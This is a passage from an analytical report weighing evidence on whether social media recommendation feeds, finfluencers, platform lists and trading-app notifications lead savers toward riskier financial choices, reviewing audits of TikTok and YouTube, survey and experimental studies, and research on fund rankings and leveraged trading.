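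Feeds also narrowed as they adapted. Accounts that saw more matching videos saw fewer distinct hashtags relative to the total, with a correlation of −0.92 for gaming accounts. But about a third of the gaming accounts' videos were still unrelated to gaming. Matching videos also tended to be longer and to have fewer likes. A saver's feed might therefore move from famous money creators to obscure ones, who could be promoting anything, but the saver's interests may have little to do with that shift, because the control accounts in the audit by Mosnar and colleagues also moved towards less popular videos without liking any.

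### Two interests in one feed

The accounts that liked both gaming and food are the most relevant to a user who enjoys both saving tips and crypto. They responded to both subjects in the same way, yet Baumann and colleagues estimated long-run shares of 49% gaming, 18% food and 33% other. Gaming therefore made up 73% of the videos that matched their interests. If crypto took the place of gaming and saving took the place of food, crypto would make up the same share of the user's financial videos, even though the user liked both equally. A feed could then lean towards risk even if premise 2 were false. If the roles were reversed, crypto's share would be only 27%.

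The averages hide a striking split between accounts. Baumann and colleagues started these accounts in pairs on the same day, with the same instructions. In three of the seven pairs, the two feeds went opposite ways:

| Start date | One account | The other account |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | 26% gaming, 60% food | 91% gaming, 2% food |
| 16 July | 1% gaming, 81% food | 79% gaming, 1% food |
| 9 August | 72% gaming, 7% food | 9% gaming, 63% food |

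In the other four pairs, gaming led in both accounts. In 12 of the 14 accounts, one of the two interests ended up as less than 20% of the feed.

The likely explanation is chance in which videos an account is shown first. An account that happens to be shown three gaming videos before its first food video will like all three, and TikTok will then show it more gaming videos. The ten-video model of Le Merrer and colleagues behaves similarly.

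Chance may explain part of gaming's overall lead. Gaming came out ahead in 11 of 14 accounts, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. But gaming also rose faster and further than food in the accounts with a single interest, which suggests a real difference between the subjects. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming may draw more engagement from users, that there may be more gaming content, or that it may be easier for the system to recognise. Accounts that skipped a subject were still shown a little of it, and that share was nearly twice as high for gaming as for food, which fits the idea that there is more gaming content.

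Two savers with the same tastes could therefore end up with very different feeds, one mostly about savings accounts and the other mostly about crypto. The second saver might complain that the algorithm had pushed them towards crypto, but the first would have nothing to report, so anyone who collected complaints would hear only about the drift towards risk. An audit that averaged many accounts could make the opposite mistake and report little escalation, even if some of the accounts had seen a great deal.

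The food and gaming test is only an analogy for financial feeds, because gaming content is not a riskier version of food content. Food and gaming are also quite separate subjects, whereas saving and crypto are both about money and share hashtags and creators. TikTok might therefore treat saving and crypto as a single interest and show crypto videos to someone who liked videos about saving. The test accounts also had both interests from the start, while the worry about financial feeds is mainly about savers who have shown no interest in crypto.

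Those savers are more like the food accounts, which skipped every gaming video. In two of these accounts, both started in late July, gaming fell to 0.6% of the feed. If finance works the same way, a saver who swipes past every crypto clip will see very few of them. The audit doesn't show what happens to a saver who watches some of them, because no account behaved that way.

### A crypto account on YouTube

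The audit that comes closest to covering speculative finance is ISD's *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026). ISD, an organisation that researches extremism, created three YouTube accounts, each registered to a US man aged 29 or 30. It assigned one account an interest in cryptocurrency, one in the video game Minecraft and one in male stand-up comedians. For each account, analysts fully watched at least 150 videos on the assigned subject, liked every one, and then played the whole list three times. The crypto list included influencers, news reports and channels about trading strategies.

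Software then recorded each account's homepage every 15 minutes for two weeks, collecting 7,895 recommendations for the crypto account. ISD sorted the videos into clusters by the language used in their titles and transcripts, and analysts checked 20 videos from each cluster. They dropped clusters with no clear subject, which left 7,161 videos for the crypto account.

About half or more of each account's recommendations matched its interest. ISD gives the range as 49–62% in its key findings but 49–68% in its detailed results, with the gaming account at 68%. The text gives no separate figure for the crypto account. The rest of the recommendations included entertainment, news, music and sport. ISD found no "rabbit holes" and no tendency to recommend much extremist or otherwise harmful content.

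This result is reassuring about extremism but has little bearing on premise 3. The account began with crypto, so it could not show whether YouTube would lead a saver there. It also watched nothing while the software was recording, so YouTube received no new evidence about the user's taste and the feedback loop could not operate. ISD concludes that the mix of recommendations will not change much without clicks and viewing. The crypto account's recommendations could have stayed just as steady on a platform where an active viewer's feed became much riskier.

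ISD's categories would also have hidden a rise in financial risk. Analysts combined clusters such as bitcoin, ethereum and stablecoins (coins designed to hold a steady value) into a single cryptocurrency category. If YouTube had replaced news about bitcoin with lessons on trading it with 50-to-1 leverage, the cryptocurrency share would have stayed the same. These lessons probably would not have counted as harmful content either. Someone could score the recorded videos for risk and compare the first week with the second, but that would still show only what happens to a user who has stopped watching.

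The comedy and gaming accounts could have been used to measure how often YouTube recommends investing videos to men who have shown no interest in money, but ISD grouped investing with other "stereotypically masculine" subjects, including cars, guns, sports and gambling. Together these made up 5–12% of recommendations. A separate figure for investing would have given a rough idea of how often exploration introduces finance to a new user.

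With only one account per interest, it is also hard to tell real changes in recommendations from chance. The share of videos on each account's interest fell around the middle of the two weeks and then recovered, never dropping below 30% on any day. ISD takes this to mean that YouTube returned to subjects it had already linked to the account, but chance could also produce similar movements. In Baumann and colleagues' audit of TikTok, two food accounts that started on the same day differed by 12 percentage points on average in their share of food videos.

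ISD's earlier work suggests that continued viewing may matter. In 2022 it ran accounts posing as Australian boys and young men and trained most of them on right-wing creators. It used two control accounts to watch only what YouTube recommended. All the accounts, including these two, received recommendations that led to the "manosphere", a loose network of misogynistic online communities. The two studies differ in country, year and starting content, so continued viewing is only one possible reason for the different results.

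### Distrust of institutions in finance videos

Some promoters present crypto as a way to escape banks and governments. Distrust of institutions could therefore link ordinary money advice to speculation, if savers who watch complaints about bank charges go on to watch people who say banks are finished. *Anti-Establishment Sentiment on TikTok* (Xu, Hasell and Tomkins, 2025) measured how common such distrust is by counting videos that criticised or expressed distrust of an institution for working against the American people.

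The study's 8,956 finance videos came from US TikTok posts in 2022 and 2023 that used the words "finance", "stocks", "crypto" or "realestate". A language model trained on human labels found distrust in 4.3% of them, compared with 45.1% of videos about conspiracy theories and 1.3% of those about wellness. In a smaller, hand-labelled sample from YouTube, the figures were 4% for finance and 20% for conspiracy theories.

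The 4.3% is approximate. In tests on videos that people had labelled, about a third of the videos the model marked as distrustful were not. False alarms could make up a larger share in finance, where genuine cases are rarer than in the test sample. Distrustful finance posts received slightly more comments and shares than other finance posts but fewer likes, so a ranking formula could place them higher or lower depending on how it weights each measure.

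Xu and colleagues also ran 48 accounts on the For You feed in late 2024. Each followed six lifestyle accounts and six news channels, logged on twice a day and had a 50% chance of watching each video, whatever it was about. Over roughly five weeks, the feed showed the accounts 37,012 videos. Only 0.48% expressed distrust, which is about 178 videos, or fewer than four per account.

These figures describe what a casual viewer sees. The accounts chose videos at random, so TikTok could not learn a preference for posts that express distrust. In the University of Michigan's *Conspiracy content drives anti-establishment sentiment on TikTok, YouTube* (2025), Xu suggests that people drawn to such posts will probably be recommended more of them. The TikTok audit of gaming and food makes this plausible, but the Michigan study did not test it.

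Distrust is also a poor measure of financial risk. A video that criticizes fund managers for their high fees may recommend a cheap index fund, while a cheerful one may promote a memecoin. The finance sample mixes stocks, crypto and property, and Xu and colleagues do not report which had the most distrust. Their results are some evidence that finance videos are not mostly anti-establishment, but they do not show how many promote speculation.

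### Who remembers seeing financial adverts

Users also see risky financial products in adverts, which the platform selects through a separate system. Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona surveyed 1,200 people in Spain online and found that 15% of poorer young people reported seeing such adverts on TikTok and Instagram, compared with 8% of richer ones. Boys and young men were especially likely to report them.

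*Young, lower-class, and algorithmically persuaded* (Sáez-Linero and Jiménez-Morales, 2025) gives weaker support for this claim than the announcement suggests. The researchers asked people aged 14 to 30 to tick the kinds of adverts they usually saw. The relevant box covered "banks, loans, and investments", so someone who had seen an advert for an ordinary savings account could tick it. The researchers estimated each person's social status from their address, using an official index of local income, education, employment and migration.

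The lowest of the four status groups had only about 72 people (6% of the sample), and the highest had about 96 (8%). If the 15% and 8% refer to these two groups, they represent about 11 and 8 people. In their main analysis, the researchers used the whole sample and found a correlation of −0.077 between status and seeing financial adverts. This is statistically significant but very small, since status accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in people's answers.

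In a second test, Sáez-Linero and Jiménez-Morales showed the surveyed adults nine real adverts that promised money or a better life, along with six others, and asked how likely they were to see something similar in their own feeds. People of lower status rated themselves slightly more likely to see adverts like the nine (a correlation of −0.090). One of the nine promoted crypto, but others offered loans, remote work or a route into the civil service, so this measure also covers much more than risky investing.

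The survey also relies on memory, and someone who is short of money may notice and remember a loan advert that a richer person scrolls past. Even if the difference is real, the ranking may not have caused it. Advertisers can choose their audience, the platform can decide which members of that audience are most likely to respond, and some groups are cheaper to reach because fewer advertisers bid for them. The researchers discuss all three possibilities but cannot separate them using their survey.

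The survey also ran only once, in the last quarter of 2023, so it can't show whether anyone's adverts became riskier, though it may show a small difference in who sees financial adverts. To find that out, researchers could collect the adverts shown to the same people over several months, or run automated accounts registered in richer and poorer areas.

### Evidence from politics and body image

Researchers have looked for escalation most often in politics, where people feared that YouTube would lead ordinary viewers to extremists. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) separates three questions: whether recommendations are biased, whether following them leads to more biased content, and whether the videos become steadily more radical. Only the third is about escalation. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports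 323 experiments with automated accounts. They studied partisan skew, which can be present from the first day without growing.

The evidence on political videos is mostly reassuring and counts against the idea that recommender systems always push people towards steadily more radical content. One large audit of YouTube found only a tiny shift towards the extremes, and the accounts that Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran ended up with less partisan videos than real far-right viewers had chosen.

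These findings about political videos may not apply to financial ones. Extreme political videos have a small audience, and platforms have been under pressure for years to stop recommending them. Crypto and trading videos have a large audience and many sponsors, and most break no platform rule. The two YouTube audits also followed lists of recommendations that a viewer can ignore, whereas TikTok plays the next video automatically.

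*The Looks Trap*, a body image audit published in December 2026 by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Harm, did report escalation. It covers "looksmaxxing", an online trend in which mostly young men try to make themselves more attractive, sometimes by dangerous methods. Faisal (2026) describes the audit's method in an article for the news site Paktechstan. Researchers registered six TikTok accounts as 13-year-old boys in the US, the UK and Ireland. They paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and building muscle, and recorded 6,781 posts over two hours of scrolling.

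One account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes. According to the Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page about the investigation, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's rules by the second hour. These included posts promoting extreme diets, dangerous changes to the body and self-harm. After the researchers simulated worsening anxiety about appearance, the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm.

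Unlike the crypto audit, this one used accounts that started with fairly mild content and kept responding to what they saw. A similar path in finance would run from budgeting tips to leveraged trading. The early results are the most relevant, since a boy who pauses on fitness videos has not asked for dangerous diets. The 19-fold rise is harder to interpret because the researchers had begun to make the accounts behave like more troubled users, and TikTok was partly responding to that change. The campaign page also omits the starting level, and a rise from 0.1% of posts to 1.9% would be very different from one from 2% to 38%.

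The campaign page mentions no comparison accounts, so it is unclear how many of the same posts TikTok would have shown to a 13-year-old who paused on football videos. The accounts also scrolled fast, through about 1,130 posts each, or one every six seconds if each account ran for two hours. At that speed, any longer pause would be a much clearer signal of interest than it would be from a real teenager who also lingers on jokes and music.

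An audit of financial feeds could use the same approach with two groups of accounts that both start by watching budgeting videos. One group would keep responding only to those videos, while the other would also pause on any clip about getting rich quickly. If speculative videos increased only in the second group, that would suggest the feed was responding to the pauses. If they also increased in the first group, but not in accounts that watched only cooking videos, that would suggest an interest in saving was enough for the feed to recommend speculative videos.

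## Whether seeing financial content changes what people buy

Premise 4 is that seeing risky financial content makes people take more risk with their money, whether the content comes from a ranked feed, a search or a friend. The studies that test this premise measure quite different things.

### Investing more, diversifying better and speculating more

The table shows three changes that a saver with $10,000 might make. In a hypothetical bad year, a diversified fund loses 20%, a single share 60% and a memecoin 99%.

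| Change | Before | After | Bad-year loss before | Bad-year loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invests more | $10,000 in savings | $7,000 in savings, $3,000 in a fund | $0 | $600 |
| Diversifies better | $7,000 in savings, $3,000 in one share | $7,000 in savings, $3,000 in a fund | $1,800 | $600 |
| Speculates more | $7,000 in savings, $3,000 in a fund | $7,000 in savings, $2,000 in a fund, $1,000 in a memecoin | $600 | $1,390 |

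A saver who moves $3,000 from savings into a fund takes more risk, but many advisers would approve, because shares have usually earned more than deposits over long periods. Moving $3,000 from one company's shares into a fund reduces risk. Critics of financial feeds fear only a third kind of move, in which the saver puts $3,000 that is already invested into a memecoin. A study that counts how many people invest, or how much, would detect only the first move, because in the other two the saver has $3,000 invested both before and after.

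### A trial with pretend money

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Social Media and Retail Investing* describes a trading game that 1,465 Canadian social media users played in autumn 2023. Each player had ten rounds to trade shares, exchange-traded funds and crypto with a fictional $10,000. Prices followed real ones from 2021 to mid-2023, but the researchers rescaled them to about $500 and invented some of the names so that players could not easily recognise the assets. Every player received a payment, and the top performers also earned a bonus.

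Between some rounds, players looked at posts modelled on those on X, Reddit and YouTube. The control group saw posts that had nothing to do with finance. Six other groups saw posts that each promoted one asset in the game, and five of those groups also got some kind of warning. Among players who saw the promotions without a warning, 38% bought the promoted asset in the next round, compared with 8% of the control group. The researchers had assigned players to groups at random, so the posts almost certainly caused the difference.

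The effect would probably be smaller outside the game. Players had few other reasons to prefer one disguised asset to another, and a post in a game can look like a hint from its designers. The researchers also excluded the 27% of recruits who failed both attention checks, so the result applies to people who read the posts, while people on a real feed swipe past many of them.

No real money was at stake, and a bonus for top performers can reward gambling. Suppose players start with $10,000 and only those who finish with more than $13,000 get the bonus. A player who puts everything into a fund certain to end at $10,500 can't win it. A coin with a one-in-five chance of ending at $15,000, and otherwise ending at $5,000, loses $3,000 on average but is the better choice for someone who wants the bonus.

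The trial also provides little evidence about risk, because it measured whether players bought the promoted asset, not how volatile their portfolios became. A player who bought a promoted share instead of a riskier coin would still count as influenced. Trading volume was about the same in every group, so the posts seem to have changed what people traded rather than how much.

Non-investors were more easily influenced than investors. Among players who saw promotions, 29% of non-investors and 21% of investors bought the promoted asset. Both figures are below 38%, so they presumably include the groups that got warnings. In the control group, investors and non-investors behaved alike. Posts styled as YouTube videos had a much stronger effect than those styled as Reddit or X posts.

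Three of the warnings reduced purchases of the promoted assets:

- **Disclosure:** a label, apparently from the platform, that pointed out possible bias and conflicts of interest in the post.
- **Prebunking:** a message from a fictitious regulator, shown before the promotion, that warned about misleading content in general.
- **Inoculation:** a message from the same regulator that gave an example of misinformation and explained its flaws.

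After prebunking or inoculation, players were still about twice as likely as the control group to buy the promoted asset, which implies that around 16% bought it. A fourth group had to click through a risk message when they tried to buy crypto or a volatile share, but this made no difference. Combining the click-through message with disclosure and inoculation worked about as well as a single effective warning. The click-through message may have failed because it came after players had decided what to buy, but a warning about losses is also easy to ignore when the money is pretend.

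### What people buy after learning one fact

In *Do You Even Crypto, Bro?*, Weber, Candia and colleagues (2026) looked at people's own finances. In spring 2025, they added an experiment to a large survey of US households. A control group received no information, and seven other groups each received one fact or chart. One group learned that Bitcoin had returned 14.3% over the past 12 months, and another saw a chart of its price. Other groups got the same kinds of information about the S&P 500 or GameStop, a volatile share popular with online traders, and one got an official inflation forecast.

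About 10,400 people then gave their ideal mix of assets for the end of the year, and 5,352 reported in a later survey whether they owned crypto. The table shows changes in percentage points relative to the control group. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Information | Expected crypto return | Desired share of wealth in crypto | Later crypto ownership |
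|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin return (14.3%) | +3.3 | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| Bitcoin chart | +1.2 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| S&P 500 return (9.7%) | −0.9 | −0.1* | −0.4* |
| S&P 500 chart | −0.5* | +0.1* | +2.3 |
| GameStop return (60.1%) | +2.5 | +0.2* | +1.1* |
| GameStop chart | +1.2 | +2.0 | −0.1* |
| Inflation forecast (2.5%) | −0.3* | −0.1* | +0.7* |

The control group wanted to hold an average of 4.3% of their financial wealth in crypto. A single fact about Bitcoin raised this by about 2 percentage points, which is $400 for someone with $20,000. People who received it also wanted to hold about 2 points more in shares and about 4 points less in cash and bank accounts.

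The rise in later ownership is the best evidence that information about crypto can lead to real purchases. About 11% of respondents owned crypto before the experiment, so an increase of 2.4 or 2.5 percentage points is substantial. But with the margin of error, each increase could be anywhere from less than half a point to more than 4 points. Respondents reported their own holdings, and this measure did not record how much they had bought.

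Some of the other results are hard to explain. The S&P 500 chart raised crypto ownership almost as much as the Bitcoin information did, although it had not made people want more crypto. The GameStop chart made people want more crypto, but they were no more likely to own it later. If the Bitcoin information worked by making people want crypto, the GameStop chart should have raised ownership too. Chance may explain part of this, and the ownership finding needs to be replicated. Weber and colleagues also ran trials in 2021 and 2022, with 18 kinds of information each, but left them out of the latest version of the paper because the groups were too small to give consistent results.

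The effect on desired holdings was largest among people who had said they didn't own crypto because they knew too little about it. They raised their desired share by 5.8 points after learning Bitcoin's return and by 4.1 points after seeing the chart. Among people who had called crypto a bad investment, the increases were only 0.9 and 0.3 points. This gap makes it less likely that people were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since the sceptics could have done that too. It also suggests that people who feel they know too little about crypto are easier to influence than people who have already rejected it.

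A video of someone celebrating a win is more persuasive than a bare figure, so a creator's post might have a larger effect. But Bitcoin's price had risen over the year in question, and an equally accurate figure after a crash might have discouraged people from buying. Creators can choose which returns to mention, and Han and colleagues assume in their model that people mostly talk about the good ones.

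### Whether the messenger matters

In a design paper also called *Finfluencers*, Haaland and Næss (2023) describe an experiment to separate a celebrity's influence from the information the celebrity gives. It uses a two-minute video about shares and another about Bitcoin, both made by the rapper Megan Thee Stallion with the payment service Cash App. They planned to recruit 3,500 US women aged 18 to 35 and divide them into five groups. Two groups would each watch one of the videos, two would each read one of the scripts, and a control group would get neither. If a video had a larger effect than its script, the extra effect would come from the celebrity or the video format.

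The design includes a measure with real money. Participants state the most they would pay for a $25 gift card that they can spend only on shares, and for another that they can spend only on crypto. A computer then draws a random amount between $0 and $25. If the draw is above the stated price, the participant gets the drawn amount in cash; if it is below, they get the card. Participants do best by stating the true value they place on each card, because someone who values the crypto card at $10 but says $20 would get the card on a draw of $15, when they would have preferred the cash. One in ten participants would have one of their choices carried out.

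It is unclear whether the experiment took place. SNF, the Norwegian research institute that published the design, still lists it with an abstract that describes the results as yet to come, and a search found no later paper reporting results.

A survey by de Goeij and Kaan tested how influencers' endorsements affected students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, using scenarios and incentives for honest answers. According to a summary from Netspar, a Dutch research network on pensions, endorsements did not change students' willingness to invest but could make them more willing to take risks. When an influencer claimed to be qualified to give financial advice, students rated the investment as up to 13.1% less risky. Students who knew more about finance were less easily influenced. These results fit premise 4 closely, because the survey measured willingness to take risks separately from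 willingness to invest. But choices in scenarios are weaker evidence than purchases, and students may not respond like other savers.

### Whom investors copy with their own money

The best evidence from real trades comes from a platform where investors in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden can see and follow one another's trades. In *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, Hull and Qi analysed 5.7 million trades by 32,000 users from 2014 to early 2023. They counted the 100 most-followed users as finfluencers.

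Followers traded more like the finfluencers they followed than like other finfluencers, but they may have followed people whose tastes they already shared. To estimate the effect of following someone, Hull and Qi used the fact that the platform made new users follow certain finfluencers automatically and changed the set over time. They argue that these assignments were close to random. A new user was 15.4 percentage points more likely to follow a finfluencer the platform had assigned.

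Following a finfluencer raised the overlap between the follower's holdings and the finfluencer's by 3.8 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The overlap in sales rose by 4.6 points, nearly tripling, while the overlap in purchases rose by only 0.3 points, or 18%. Followers seem to have copied finfluencers' sales much more than their purchases.

Users copied purchases of exchange-traded funds and index funds, but not purchases of risky securities such as leveraged products. This is evidence against a simple version of premise 4, in which followers who see someone make a leveraged bet then make one themselves. If the result holds elsewhere, people may watch speculative traders and copy only their safer choices.

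However, the result may not apply to TikTok, because everyone in the data had chosen to join a social trading platform and received plain notifications of trades, not videos designed to persuade. Hull and Qi also did not know how much users spent on each copied purchase. The assignments might also have been less random than they seem. If the platform chose finfluencers whose favourite shares were fashionable at the time, new users might have bought those shares anyway.

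### Twitter and share ownership

Müller, Pan and Schwarz (2024), in *Social Media and Stock Market Participation*, used county-level US data and found that social media use increased ordinary investing. They estimated that 10% more Twitter use in a county raised share ownership by about 2.5%, or 1.8% with their full set of controls.

Residents of counties where many people use Twitter may also be richer or more interested in technology, so simply comparing those counties with others would mislead. Müller and colleagues instead compared counties by how many people had attended the March 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas, where Twitter, then new, happened to surge in popularity. Attendees told friends and family at home about it, and counties with more attendees had more Twitter users for years afterwards. Share ownership in those counties had followed the same trend as elsewhere since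 1990, and it rose faster than elsewhere only after Twitter became popular nationally in 2009–10.

The study looked at real investments, but its main measure, the dividends people report on their tax returns, would miss most speculation because crypto, options and many volatile shares pay no dividends. A rise in reported dividends can also mean that existing shareholders own more shares, not that more people own them. However, Müller and colleagues found in separate survey data that Twitter use made people more likely to own shares and to consider them the best long-term investment.

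Müller and colleagues also found signs of speculation. When GameStop and other "meme stocks" soared in early 2021, Google searches for them rose more in the counties where the festival had boosted Twitter use. But people may have searched for the shares without buying them, and the researchers had no data on how volatile people's portfolios were. They conclude that it is unclear whether the overall effect was good or bad for investors.

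The main estimates compare 2005 with 2015, when Twitter's feed was still largely chronological, so they measure the effect of access to the platform and its conversations, not the effect of a modern ranked feed.

### Prompts to learn about investing

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Transmission of Financial Knowledge*, studied a Chinese investment platform with over a billion users. In January 2023 the platform sent messages to randomly chosen users, encouraging them to visit its automated adviser and its section of forums, articles and short videos. The researchers compared 62,293 people who received a message with the same number who did not. None had invested on the platform before.

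Only 1,299 people in the first group, or 2.1%, used the services during the following month, compared with 34 in the second. They spent about 77 seconds there on average and ended up with about 416 yuan ($58) more in mutual funds than people who had received no message. The difference averages about 9 yuan, or a little over a dollar, across everyone who got a message. The people who responded may also have already been more interested in investing.

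Guo and colleagues report that using the services led people to invest more, diversify better and earn higher returns for the risk they took. The last two results are less impressive than they sound, because everyone started with no investments and buying any fund raises a diversification score from zero.

To measure returns relative to risk, they used the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a safe deposit rate by its volatility:

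Sharpe ratio = (return − deposit rate) ÷ volatility

Anyone who held no funds was assigned a ratio of zero. Someone who then bought a fund that earned 1 percentage point more than deposits, with a volatility of 2%, would appear to have improved by 0.5. The result therefore shows that the new investors tended to earn more than the deposit rate, but not that they became better at choosing investments.

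Few of them bought shares, even through a fund. Guo and colleagues' estimates imply that about 30 to 90 of the 1,299 bought anything with exposure to shares. The study covered only mutual funds, so it could not detect a move into options or small tokens. It shows that financial content can encourage fairly safe investing when the platform offers diversified funds alongside it, but a feed full of links to crypto exchanges doesn't offer those funds.

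### Self-selection in surveys of followers

In the Ontario Securities Commission's separate survey of 655 Canadian investors, 35% had made a financial decision based on a finfluencer's advice. These investors were 4.9 times as likely as the others to trade several times a week, and 3.2 times as likely to accept moderate risk for a higher return. As in the US and Australian surveys of social media users, self-selection could explain these differences.

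Suppose 30% of people who follow crypto creators trade crypto, compared with 5% of those who don't, a gap of 25 percentage points. If 25% of the followers already traded before they followed any of these creators, the share who trade rose by only 5 points after they did. If the share among non-followers rose from 3% to 5% over the same period, the increase among followers was only 3 points larger, about an eighth of the original gap.

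Even those 3 points may not be caused by the content, because people often start following crypto creators when they are already thinking about buying. Random assignment solves this problem, so small experiments can be better evidence than large surveys.

### Short experiments and months of scrolling

Weber and colleagues' participants saw one fact or chart, and the Ontario players saw six promotional posts in a single session. A TikTok user might see a thousand trading clips in a year. If each clip had an independent 0.1% chance of leading a saver to buy something speculative, 63% of savers would do so after a thousand clips (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But if only 5% of savers were open to persuasion, the share who bought could not pass 5%, however many clips they saw. An experiment with one clip could not distinguish these cases, because the first clip could have the same small effect in both.

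Repeated exposure could also weaken the effect. A saver who watches for months will see some tokens collapse and some confident predictions fail. The large response among people who knew little about crypto suggests that the first clip may matter most, because it introduces an unfamiliar product. But a viewer may come to trust a creator over time. In the Ontario survey, investors generally distrusted financial advice on social media but were more willing to trust the finfluencers they followed. An experiment that uses posts from strangers would not measure this trust.

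Experiments often remove obstacles to buying. A player in a trading game can buy a coin with one click, whereas a real saver may have to open an account, prove their identity and transfer money, which gives them time to reconsider. This difference matters less for someone who already has an account, and many trading apps have made these steps quick.

### What would count as a good test

A convincing test would change what savers see for several months and then check their accounts to see what they bought. Researchers could recruit people who watch financial videos but have never traded speculative products. For a random half of these people, software would replace most speculative clips with mild ones. Removing speculative clips is more ethical than adding them, since added clips might lead people to lose money. Using other financial videos as replacements would keep the amount of financial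 content the same, so any difference between the groups would come from the kind of content.

The researchers would collect records from banks, brokers and crypto exchanges with participants' permission. They would need to measure how much people invested, how diversified their holdings were, and how much they put into volatile or leveraged products, relative to their savings. They should also record losses and continue long enough to include a falling market.

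An experiment that showed some savers fewer speculative clips would have to be large, because few savers start speculating in any given period. Suppose 4% of those with an unchanged feed start within six months, compared with 3% of those who see fewer clips. Researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would also need to account for people who drop out and for speculative content that participants see on other apps.

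## Whether ranking and notifications change how much risk people take

Premise 5 is that the design of the ranking is a cause of risk-taking, so a different design would reduce it. To test this, researchers need groups of people who see different designs and a record of what each group buys. Brokers and fund platforms have both, because they decide how to display investments and process the orders. Social platforms usually have no record of what their users buy, so most of the evidence comes from trading apps.

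A ranking can change what people do without changing their risk. A saver who buys the first fund on a list instead of an almost identical one below it would lose about as much in a crash. Someone who makes 20 trades a month instead of 10 may pay more in fees but hold investments that are just as risky.

### Lists of top performers

In *The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors*, Zhu, He and Hu (2023) studied 12,441 people who bought funds through a large e-commerce platform in 2015 and 2016. When someone opened a fund's page, the platform showed the five funds of the same type with the highest returns over the past year.

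Zhu and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing funds ranked third to fifth, which appear on the list, with funds ranked sixth to eighth, which do not. Comparing the top five with all other funds would mislead, because funds with high returns attract buyers anyway. Returns fall gradually from one rank to the next. If the fifth fund has returned 46% and the sixth 45%, for example, few buyers would care about the difference. If purchases drop sharply after the fifth fund, the list is the likely cause.

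Funds just inside the list sold 5.6% more than funds just outside it. Sales did not drop significantly between fourth and fifth place, or between sixth and seventh, which supports the idea that the list itself affected sales.

The 5.6% figure may understate the rise in purchases. The researchers took logarithms of daily purchase counts, and there must have been many days when nobody in the sample bought a given fund. Zero has no logarithm, so they presumably added a constant, such as one, to each count. In that case, 5.6% is the increase in the adjusted count, which is smaller than the percentage increase in purchases themselves.

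This would also explain why the effect in every social-status group was smaller than the overall figure. Zhu and colleagues scored status from income, education and debts, and found that the list raised purchases by 4.1% in the low group, 2.0% in the middle group and 1.6% in the high group. With a constant added, a group that makes more purchases will show a larger effect even if every group responds equally, and 78% of the investors were in the low group. The evidence that poorer and less educated people follow the list more is therefore weaker than these figures suggest.

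People who bought listed funds earned 0.89 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) less than people who bought funds just below the cutoff, or about 9 cents on $1,000. If the unit should be percentage points, the loss is about $9. The shortfall was 1.13 for the low-status group and 1.11 for the middle group. Only the low-status group's shortfall was statistically significant, but that group also had more than three times as many purchases to analyse, so the two groups may have done equally badly. The high-status group did slightly better with listed funds, though chance could explain that.

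One reason for the poor results is that exceptional returns rarely last. Three months later, the average annual return of the listed funds had fallen from 57% to 34%, and that of the funds just below them from 46% to 31%. Buyers of listed funds had also spent about a minute less on each fund they looked at.

None of this shows that the list made anyone take more risk. The funds' risk levels did not jump at the cutoff, so the list moved purchases between funds of similar risk. A list sorted by past returns may still favour volatile funds, since the best performers in any year often include some that made big bets, but a comparison at the cutoff cannot detect that.

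Robinhood, a US trading app popular with beginners, has a list of shares whose prices have just moved sharply. In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022) concluded that such features partly explain why Robinhood users crowd into attention-grabbing shares. They used data on how many users held each share between May 2018 and August 2020.

Robinhood's "Top Mover" list contains the 20 shares with the largest price changes that day, whether up or down. Most financial websites list gainers and losers separately. Barber and colleagues found that Robinhood users bought big losers about as keenly as big gainers, while small investors in general much preferred gainers. The list could have caused this difference, but Robinhood might also have attracted more bargain hunters.

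A second test deals with this objection. Only companies worth more than $300 million can appear on the list. Companies worth $300–350 million gained more Robinhood users after a large price move than companies worth $250–300 million whose shares had moved by a similar amount. When the researchers repeated the test at $250 million, where the list has no cutoff, they found no such difference.

These results are closer to premise 5 than the fund list results are, because a share that has moved 20% in a day is usually volatile. But the data show only how many people held each share, not what else they held. Someone who bought a top mover may have sold something just as risky to pay for it.

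For each day, Barber and colleagues identified the roughly ten shares with the largest percentage rise in the number of Robinhood users holding them. Over the next month, these shares did 4.7% worse than the market on average. But Robinhood users as a whole did not do reliably worse than standard benchmarks, so these results do not describe how the typical user's account performed.

### Messages that prompt leveraged trades

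The most direct evidence on risk comes from phone notifications. In *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking* (2020), Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam studied a broker whose customers chose the leverage for each contract for difference, up to ten times their stake for shares. In February 2017 the broker began sending short messages, such as a note that a share had fallen by more than 5%, and by the end of March 2018 it had sent over 20 million. The messages contained only public information, so they gave recipients no real advantage.

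For each recipient who traded the share within 24 hours of the message, Arnold and colleagues compared the leverage of that trade with the leverage of the person's last trade in the week before. They then made the same comparison for people who traded the same share at the same time without a message. The effect is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (leverage after − leverage before, with message) − (leverage after − leverage before, without message)

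Leverage rose by 0.19, for example from 5.00 to 5.19, which the researchers call 19 percentage points. On a stake of $1,000, this increases the position from $5,000 to $5,190, and the loss from a 10% fall in the share price from $500 to $519. The rise is about an eighth of the amount by which one investor's leverage typically varied from trade to trade.

The messages probably added more risk by prompting extra trades than by raising leverage. Recipients' trading in the share jumped in the first hours after a message, and they took larger positions. About 1.4% of messages were followed by a trade within 24 hours, and half of those trades came within 81 minutes. A message that leads someone to open a $5,000 position they would not otherwise have opened adds far more risk than an extra 0.19 of leverage on a trade they had already planned.

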